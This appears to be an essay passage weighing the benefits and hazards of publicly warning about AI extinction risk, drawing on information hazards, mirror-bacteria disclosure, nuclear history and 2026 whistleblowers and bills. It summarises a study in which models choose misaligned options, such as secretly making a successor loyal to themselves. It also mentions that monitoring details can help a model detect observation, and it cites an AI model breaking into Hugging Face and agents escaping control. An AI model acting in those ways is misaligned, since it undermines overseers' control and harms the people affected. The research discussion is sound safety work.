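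A memorandum by two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, did most to persuade the British government to pursue a bomb, so Bostrom and colleagues give Rotblat too much credit when they say he triggered the project. But Frisch and Peierls were also worried about a German bomb, as was Albert Einstein when he signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The German project never came close to a weapon, and Rotblat eventually left the American one after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The public, who might have asked whether there was really a race, learned hardly any of this until the bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

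The claim most likely to start a race is that the winner will dominate everyone else. People make this claim without any thought of extinction. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Someone who fears superintelligence can leave this claim out, and has a good reason to dispute it, because no one wins a race to build an uncontrollable machine. Public warnings also reveal much less now than they did in 2010, because investors in 2026 already know that AI could be powerful.

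### Ideas that help someone do harm

A different worry is that warnings contain something a malicious person can use. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can do harm. (He left out false information, so if Pinker is right that the danger is imaginary, warnings about it might be harmful but wouldn't be information hazards.) Three of his categories matter most here:

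- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once skilled physicists have the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, they can work out the rest. Just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing to something that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an expert who names the worst of them saves an enemy the trouble of searching.

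Attention hazards, in which a warning gives someone a harmful idea, do occur. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul two years later. Al-Qaeda's attempts to make such weapons achieved little, but the warnings that prompted them came from experts who had hoped to protect the public.

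A general warning about superintelligence contains almost no hazardous data. The idea has been public for more than seventy years, and ChatGPT did far more than any essay to show what was possible. An attention hazard is more plausible. Critch and Krueger describe a military or terrorist organisation that builds a dangerous AI in the mistaken hope of controlling it and using it to threaten enemies. Public discussion of superintelligence might give such a group the idea. But at present the group would need chips, money and staff on the scale of a leading AI company, which few terrorist groups have.

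It is riskier to announce that an AI already on sale can help with a particular step in making a weapon, because a reader could act on that right away. Someone who discovers such a weakness should give the details to the company and the government. Until the company has fixed it, they should tell the public only that the weakness exists, which is enough for people to demand better safeguards.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an enemy who notices that people are hiding an idea will guess that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission in Western journals. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too. Rival governments would probably notice if the best-known AI researchers all stopped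 mentioning superintelligence at the same time.

Fear of information hazards can also stop people from preventing the catastrophe. Critch and Krueger list social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely, including unsafe races and poor discussion of the danger. They think discussion could get worse because of false alarms, party politics or the subject's association with science fiction, or because researchers come to see what they know about the danger as too hazardous to share. They want somebody to track whether AI researchers feel comfortable telling each other and the public what they think.

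A related problem, which Bostrom describes, is that serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because they don't want to be taken for cranks too. Important research then goes undone. A rule that respectable people shouldn't talk about superintelligence would make this worse.

### One mistaken optimist is enough

Suppose that ten researchers independently discover a cheap way to train a dangerous AI, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for humanity, and each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly judging whether to publish. If each acts on their own judgement, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That leaves about a 65 per cent chance that somebody publishes, even though any one of them would probably make the right decision.

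Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking that an action is beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* at 10 per cent, it rises quickly as the group grows:

| People who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
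| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the goods are worth. In the example, the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or reckless and the researchers as a group have no bias towards publishing.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, by which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can start by comparing their evidence and reasoning. If that is impossible, or they still disagree, each can imagine that all the others have decided against publishing and ask whether publishing still seems wise. In one of the paper's worked examples, a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1. If only one person can act, that person should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two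 people, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

Rational caution of this kind removes much of the problem, and *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every group of well-meaning agents. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

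This objection has some merit, because having many independent judges helps when publication would do good. If ten researchers know of a real danger and each has a 50 per cent chance of being too timid to report it, the chance that all ten keep quiet is only about one in 1,000. The curse can also lead to too much secrecy. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it arises whenever one member of a group can block something, as any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If five managers at an AI company can each veto the release of a safety finding, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, they will block about 41 per cent of the findings that the public ought to see.

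The curse is a good reason not to publish a hazardous technical discovery before consulting others who understand it. It gives much less reason for silence about extinction in general, because thousands of people have already spoken about it publicly. If the most careful researchers followed the principle anyway and stopped mentioning the danger, the public would hear about it only from people who ignored the principle, who would probably be less careful about what they said.

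### How biologists disclosed the danger of mirror bacteria

A group of biologists recently had to decide whether to publicise a possible extinction risk in their own field. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but all known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would reverse this. The immune system recognises microbes partly by the handedness of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their defences. Most of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

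The danger of mirror bacteria was easy to miss. In 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, a biologist who attended, recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease was there. Two chemists at Purdue University had warned long before, in response to a 1992 experiment with mirror proteins, that escaped mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack from ordinary life. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, report that interest in making mirror organisms nevertheless grew over the following decades.

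Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to worry about mirror cells after 2019. In February 2022 he explained his fears privately, over dinner, to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, and hoped to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could find one. By early 2024 a larger group, including scientists who had wanted to build mirror cells, was systematically trying to disprove the danger. "We've all done our best to shoot it down. And we failed," Vaughn Cooper, a member of the group, told The New York Times (2024).

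Members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, and talked to the Chinese government indirectly. Glass told Ornes that they were trying not to blindside anybody. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in the journal *Science*. They said that most of them had been sceptical at first, and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

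A 299-page companion volume, the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, explains why the scientists went public. They conceded that warning people about a threat draws attention to it and isn't always the best way to deal with it. But well-meaning scientists were on course to build mirror bacteria and might have made them more dangerous for innocent reasons, such as enabling them to digest ordinary glucose so that they would grow in standard laboratory conditions.

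The scientists also thought that openness would make misuse harder. Building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and years of work. A malicious group could hardly manage that without unwitting help from honest scientists and funders, who can refuse only if they know about the danger.

The group limited the risk of publishing mainly by speaking early. Its published reasons don't mention withholding any details. They name the glucose modification, and the *Science* article lists components that nobody should make, including a complete mirror genome. Nobody has a working recipe, so the scientists had none to leave out. The same list would be far more dangerous in twenty years if laboratories had made all the components by then and a malicious reader only had to combine them.

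The warning doesn't seem to have started a race. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists who had hoped to make a mirror cell, abandoned the work. In 2025 two of the 38 wrote for Think Global Health that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* records that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium.

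Critics have complained about excessive caution instead. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks that mirror organisms are far beyond current science and that speculation shouldn't hold up research with medical uses. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, puts the danger at "about position 382 on my list".

Only a few scientists wanted to make mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues judged the benefits limited, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. By contrast, companies expect enormous profits from more capable AI, so a warning is less likely to stop them and more likely to attract rivals. The success of the mirror-life warning therefore doesn't prove that warnings about AI are harmless.

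The biologists' procedure is easier to apply to AI. Someone who thinks they have found a new and specific way for AI to cause a catastrophe can first ask experts from other fields to prove them wrong, then tell the people who would have to act, and then publish. Unlike private briefings, publication also lets outsiders examine the danger. One reader who commented on the *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* on the Effective Altruism Forum was glad to have a worst case that people could discuss in detail, and thought that the secrecy around biological dangers had made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious those dangers were.

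### Stories that AI systems learn from

Warnings about AI might also affect the AI itself. Language models learn by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, including research on deceptive AI and the plots of films about murderous computers. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If most of the AIs in that text lie and seize power, the model may predict that an AI assistant will do the same, and act accordingly. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

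Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced most of the discussion of AI with other text. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

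The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one scenario, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' stated goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

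| What the model read | Covered questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9 | 6 |

The extra stories of bad behaviour raised misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent on the covered questions and did not raise them on the others. The increase is hard to interpret because both figures are close to the 50 per cent expected from a model that picked answers at random. The amount of added text was also huge, at about 5.5 billion tokens, or roughly four million newspaper articles of a thousand words each.

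The filtered model is better evidence for the worry, since it chose the misaligned option much less often on both sets of questions. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines like HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. We can't tell how much of the difference came from removing researchers' warnings, how much from removing the stories, and how much from the model knowing less about AI.

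After this stage, companies train a model further to be a helpful and harmless assistant before releasing it, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this too. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because further training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to recognise. The stories about badly behaved AIs did have a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment where the researchers added them only late in training.

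These results come from small models choosing between two written options. The models were too weak to carry out a long plan or use tools, so the study measured their stated choices rather than their actions. Tice and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance, and they left out several training methods that the leading companies use. Larger models might absorb more from their training text, or further training might remove more of what they absorb. The study makes it reasonable to worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, but it can't show how much a newspaper article adds to the danger.

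The research also offers a much better remedy than silence. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training data worked better than filtering, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers added them only in roughly the last tenth of the initial training. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points. A developer can add these stories without asking anyone to stop writing, whereas a campaign for silence would leave decades of stories about treacherous machines online. Many of the helpful stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so removing every mention of the danger might make them less effective.

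Some technical text may still be worth keeping away from AI systems. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being watched. Human researchers need to read such material, so it should be published but kept out of training data. Researchers who publish test questions for AI already include a unique string of characters so that developers can find and remove the questions. Researchers could mark descriptions of monitoring methods in the same way.

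## What does public discussion achieve that private expert work does not?

Even if warnings don't make the danger worse, they may be pointless. If experts can deal with the danger privately, public discussion adds little or nothing, and *m* in the break-even calculation is close to zero. Physicists once assessed a possible extinction risk in secret and got the right answer.

### A secret calculation

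In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. That would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the worry to colleagues on the American bomb project, including Hans Bethe, who headed its theoretical division. Arthur Compton, another leader of the project, later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a remark quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bethe and others calculated that hot air would radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it. The project tested the first bomb, Trinity, in July 1945.

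Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a report that stayed secret until the 1970s. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unreasonable to expect, but called further work "highly desirable". Häggström compares this with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and that further research was needed. He says that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without being sure. The comparison is broadly fair, but he writes as if the physicists had their report before the Trinity test. They finished it thirteen months after the test, and the people at Trinity relied on earlier calculations.

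Secrecy probably did little harm to the physics, since most of the people who could have checked it were already working on the bomb. A public warning in 1942 would also have revealed to Germany what the Americans were building. But the physicists also decided how much risk was acceptable, which was not a question of physics. Compton reportedly said in 1959 that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Nobody outside the project could object to that figure. According to Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, there is no evidence that the scientists even told the civilian authorities about the risk.

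In March 1946, one outsider did object to a later test. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist, feared that exploding a bomb underwater might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried more that the public would later discover that scientists had taken such a gamble on flimsy evidence, and would turn against science altogether.

In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a nuclear bomb could still ignite the atmosphere. He was wrong, and Bethe and others said so with some scorn. But Dudley had also asked for someone to repeat the calculations on a modern computer, and this seems to have prompted two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to do so. In 1979 they published a paper showing that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Any physicist could check the paper,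 whereas nobody outside the Manhattan Project could check the original calculations in 1945.

### A public campaign

In 1983 Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*, and four colleagues calculated that fires after a nuclear war would fill the upper atmosphere with soot and block sunlight for months, an effect known as nuclear winter. According to *Nuclear winter*, a study of the implications for American and Soviet strategy, even a relatively small war might do this, and temperatures might fall far below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sagan told the public in a Sunday newspaper supplement and at a conference, weeks before *Science* printed the technical paper. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) complained that publicising results this way was more like stock-market manipulation than honest inquiry.

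Publicity also brought scrutiny. Sagan's team had used a simple model that left out winds and the warmth of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a fuller model that showed much milder cooling. More recent studies have again found severe effects, and scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

Government scientists had been studying the same question in private. In an internal 1983 study, Livermore scientists estimated that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30°C and cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more. The public learned of the study only recently, according to the National Security Archive text that Portside (2024) reprinted. The Livermore scientists may have overestimated the cooling, as Sagan's team seems to have done. But if they had published in 1983, the idea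 would have been much harder to dismiss as one celebrity's politics.

The campaign didn't change American strategy. The Pentagon accepted that nuclear war could cause a civilisation-ending freeze but saw no need to rethink its plans (Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*). At the hearing, Sagan said he would have given the Pentagon's paper a D, and the official Richard Perle called Sagan's remarks "shallow" and "demagogic". Consultants had privately told the Pentagon that evacuating cities might not help people survive in the long run. The public learned of this because a newspaper obtained their report under the Freedom of Information Act (Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*). The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later said that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to his disarmament policy,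 though the Soviet Union could also no longer afford the arms race.

Sagan lost some credibility through the campaign. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might ruin harvests across South Asia. It didn't, and critics have cited that mistake ever since to argue against the theory of nuclear winter.

Private work suited the question of whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, because a calculation could settle it and the people who did the calculation were close to the people who could cancel the test. AI is more like nuclear winter in both respects. Nobody can calculate whether a superintelligence would be safe, and the alignment researchers who worry about it can't stop their own companies, let alone rival ones, so they need other people to act.

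### Common knowledge

People may already be worried about superintelligent AI and still do nothing, because each of them thinks they are alone. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a dinner with an elected official. Soares had urged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI, but the boldest said only that it might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that this was a small worry compared with superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", which might start within three years.

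Before the official spoke, several people at that table may have shared the same fear without knowing it. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters when people will act only if they expect others to act too. A senator may be willing to vote for limits on AI, but not to be the only one. A company may be willing to slow down if its rivals do. Experts could convince all 100 senators in separate briefings, and each senator might still think the other 99 were unconvinced. At a public hearing with the same experts, the senators would also learn about each other's views.

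In his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, Pinker explains that dictators fear public protest, even when everybody already hates them, because a crowd in a square shows each person in it how many others agree. This theory sits awkwardly with his recommendation of restraint, because it implies that a public warning can show people who worry privately that others share their concern.

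But Pinker could use the theory to defend his own view. Common knowledge also causes bank runs, in which people who trust their bank still withdraw their savings because they expect everyone else to. If everyone knew that everyone expected extinction, people might abandon the effort to prevent it in the same way. Companies also have more reason to race if they all know that their rivals are racing. Public discussion is therefore much more useful if it makes it common knowledge that most people would accept limits if others did, rather than that everyone expects to die.

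### Ten people and one early speaker

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on who goes first. His main example was riots, but the same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose that ten researchers at a company all fear superintelligence, and each will say so publicly once enough of the others have. Two of them need one other person to have spoken. Of the remaining eight, one needs two others, the next needs three, and so on up to nine. None of them will speak first, but if any one of them did, the other nine would follow.

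Nobody is willing to go first, so nobody speaks, and an outsider might conclude that the company has no worried researchers. Suppose one of the two boldest resigns and speaks anyway. The other, who was waiting for one person to speak, then speaks too. Next comes the person who was waiting for two, and so on until all ten have spoken.

| What happens | How many speak |
|---|---|
| Nobody goes first | 0 |
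| One of the two boldest speaks anyway | 10 |
| The same, but the person who needed 2 others now needs 3 | 2 |
| All ten are offered a letter that appears only if all ten sign | 10 |

In the third row, one person is slightly more cautious, and the same act of courage produces two speakers instead of ten. The number of people who speak is therefore a poor guide to how good the warning was or how many people agreed with it. The last row works because each of the ten is willing to speak alongside the other nine, so nobody has to go first.

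The example assumes that all ten are already worried. If they aren't, an early speaker reveals nothing and persuades nobody without a good argument. People can also join in because others have, without thinking the matter through, and then a false belief spreads as easily as a true one. Ten people who speak one after another may therefore provide only one or two independent judgements.

### The one-sentence statement of 2023

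On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence joint statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

In a short introduction, the centre said that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told *The New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private.

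After the statement was published, nobody could reasonably say that only cranks and science-fiction fans worried about extinction, even though it contained no new evidence and had almost no value as research. Because it was so short, people who disagreed about other questions could sign it, but this also limited what became common knowledge. The signatories didn't say how likely extinction was or what anyone should do, so a company head could sign and keep building the technology without contradicting the statement.

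### Why worried people hold back

Many people who believe in the danger still say less than they think, often for sensible reasons. They don't want to seem odd. They are afraid of causing panic, or of making AI a party issue, as happened with climate change in the United States, so that one party opposes any measure because the other supports it. Some also worry about their contracts and jobs.

Häggström's blog post of 27 October 2017, in which he admits to some of these reasons, also shows how restraint can affect a whole field. He notes that nearly everyone in it, including him, repeated the assurance that superhuman AI was not imminent, although he had been "quietly wondering" what the evidence was. If others had the same doubts, each would have heard a confident consensus and taken it as a reason to keep quiet. The doubts might have been mistaken, but nobody could find out how common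 they were.

In the 2023 essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour attacked people who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder to appear reasonable. They argued that this misleads the public and makes it harder for people who want the same thing to find each other and work together. "Lying" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A campaigner who wants a ban may honestly support a safety test as a first step, but would be lying if they said that a safety test is all anyone needs.

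Soares makes a similar case and adds some evidence. Before his and Yudkowsky's book came out in 2025, they asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares had expected a much worse response to a book that says everyone will die. But most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately wouldn't endorse it publicly. People who agree to read a book and write a blurb for it also tend to be sympathetic to it, and Soares ends his post by asking readers to order copies.

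Soares also disagrees with a friend who helped to draft California's 2024 safety bill. The friend thought that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares thought that the bill was already so mild that it was self-defeating, because people who really believed that everyone might die would ask for more than annual reports. In his view, politicians understandably took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry and opposed it on those grounds. Soares admits that the bill's veto fits both explanations, and his friend points out that frankness might work in 2025 and still have failed earlier.

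Neither Soares's evidence nor his friend's can settle the matter, but cautious people tend to overlook that each toned-down warning makes the next frank one sound more extreme. However, Soares also advises people to treat the danger as an obvious threat and to ask sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates don't. This is poor advice for talking to someone who has heard other eminent scientists say the opposite. People can speak about the danger without embarrassment and still admit that the question is open.

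### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with our lives. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately" (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). He left two months before his shares would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), so he gave up money to say this.

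Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then backed him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to Fortune (2026). A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate. This looks much like the example of the ten researchers, although nobody knows what these three would have said if Coxon had stayed.

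Coxon's post had more than 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Earlier warnings had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 (about a million in two days). Leike was much better known than Coxon and made a similar complaint.

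So the argument can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was readier to listen because most Americans had turned against new data centres by the spring of 2026. He also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more and more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as well as false ones, so the 110 million views are evidence that the warning spread, but not evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

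Politicians responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Early in 2025, according to Soares, Cruz had asked Elon Musk rather dismissively about killer robots. On 12 September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to pace the growth of AI's capabilities, and SmarterArticles reports that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards called the fear a hoax.

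### Which came first?

Several of the AI bills in Congress predate Coxon's resignation. OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face in July. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing AI models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act the same month. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, announced a bill on AI systems that improve themselves and used the break-in as its main example. Senator Bernie Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it after the resignation, later that month, as Barrett (2026) describes in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

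| Bill | Made public in 2026 | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, first version | July | Require transparency and independent assessments |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July | Set up testing before release |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | August | Track how well AI can do AI research |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI |
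| *Coxon resigns* | *8 September* | |
| SAFE AI Act | 19 November | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Early December | Require approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | By early December | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models |

The warnings may have made the later bills stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act the most comprehensive so far. The SAFE AI Act is the first to directly address the pace of development, and it would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research. A supporter of the first FRONTIER Act had praised it for replacing fifty states' differing rules, but none of the three main bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws.

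But between August and December, data centres also became more unpopular, and the Democrats won the midterm elections. The people behind the measures usually give more than one reason. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline, Don Beyer cited "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts", while his co-sponsor Sara Jacobs mentioned only the incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published on 16 September, a coalition of campaign groups cited both the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers.

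Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, gives the best evidence that the warnings themselves mattered. Five days after Coxon's post, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that there had been a lot of warnings that week and that Congress had to heed them. He added that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" from experts and companies, but wasn't sure that everyone in Congress had. After the September warnings, he could assume his colleagues had heard about it too. However, he had proposed other AI measures before then, and he also cited AI agents escaping control, so he might have written the same bill without Coxon's post.

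We can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the incidents, but both were public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before it knew whose AI was responsible. If the two companies had taken the quiet approach and settled the matter privately, legislators would have had neither the incident nor the warnings to cite. Legislators still needed experts to work out what the bills should contain, and public attention gave Beyer a reason to ask them for comments on his.

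### The objection that little has changed

SmarterArticles looked at the same weeks and concluded that "nothing happened". Insiders had raised the alarm, company heads had agreed, and legislators had begun drafting, yet there were no mass petitions, boycotts or single-issue voters. AI was not among the sixteen worries that Gallup asked Americans about in March.

The observation about ordinary people is mostly right, but a warning can work without mass protest. Physicists and diplomats can act on it, and so can a few hundred legislators who have noticed that their voters are uneasy. The essay appeared on 12 October, before the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. The president calls the fear of extinction a hoax, but by early December a White House body in his administration had also given the leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and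 colleagues.

A stronger version of the objection is that none of this has made anyone safer yet. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached a full House vote by mid-September. None of the three main bills was law by 4 December, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor. The revised FRONTIER Act had, at least for the moment, lost the Republican who co-led the original. People who fear polarisation would expect such a loss, though one changed co-sponsor is weak evidence.

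Nuclear winter is a discouraging precedent, since the Pentagon accepted that the danger was real but kept its strategy. Congress could likewise agree that AI might kill everyone and then pass no law, or pass one too late. If the SAFE AI Act became law, the government could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the Act's other measures would take eighteen months to start.

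## Are people inside AI companies free to speak about the risk?

AI companies now hold much of the best evidence about the danger. An outsider can question a chatbot, but can't see how a company's unreleased models behaved in testing or what its engineers wrote to each other afterwards. Legislators and voters therefore rely on what the companies' staff are allowed to say and what outside evaluators are allowed to publish.

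Even a tolerant employer can make people more careful about what they say. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, nobody had silenced him, and he said the company had acted very responsibly. But he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He has warned about extinction ever since, and sharing the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics brought him a larger audience. However, he was 75 when he left and had sold a company to Google, so resigning was much easier for him than it would be for a young engineer.

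### What OpenAI asked people to sign

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, had shares worth nearly $2 million at stake.

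The secrecy clause made the agreement much worse because an outsider who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

OpenAI backed down within days. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company told former staff that it would not take their shares or hold them to the promise. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms. It said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. Sayidali and colleagues attribute OpenAI's retreat to the press coverage, since the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

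### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to

1. stop using contracts or money to prevent people from criticising them over risks;
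2. provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. support open criticism, and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after other ways of reporting it have failed.

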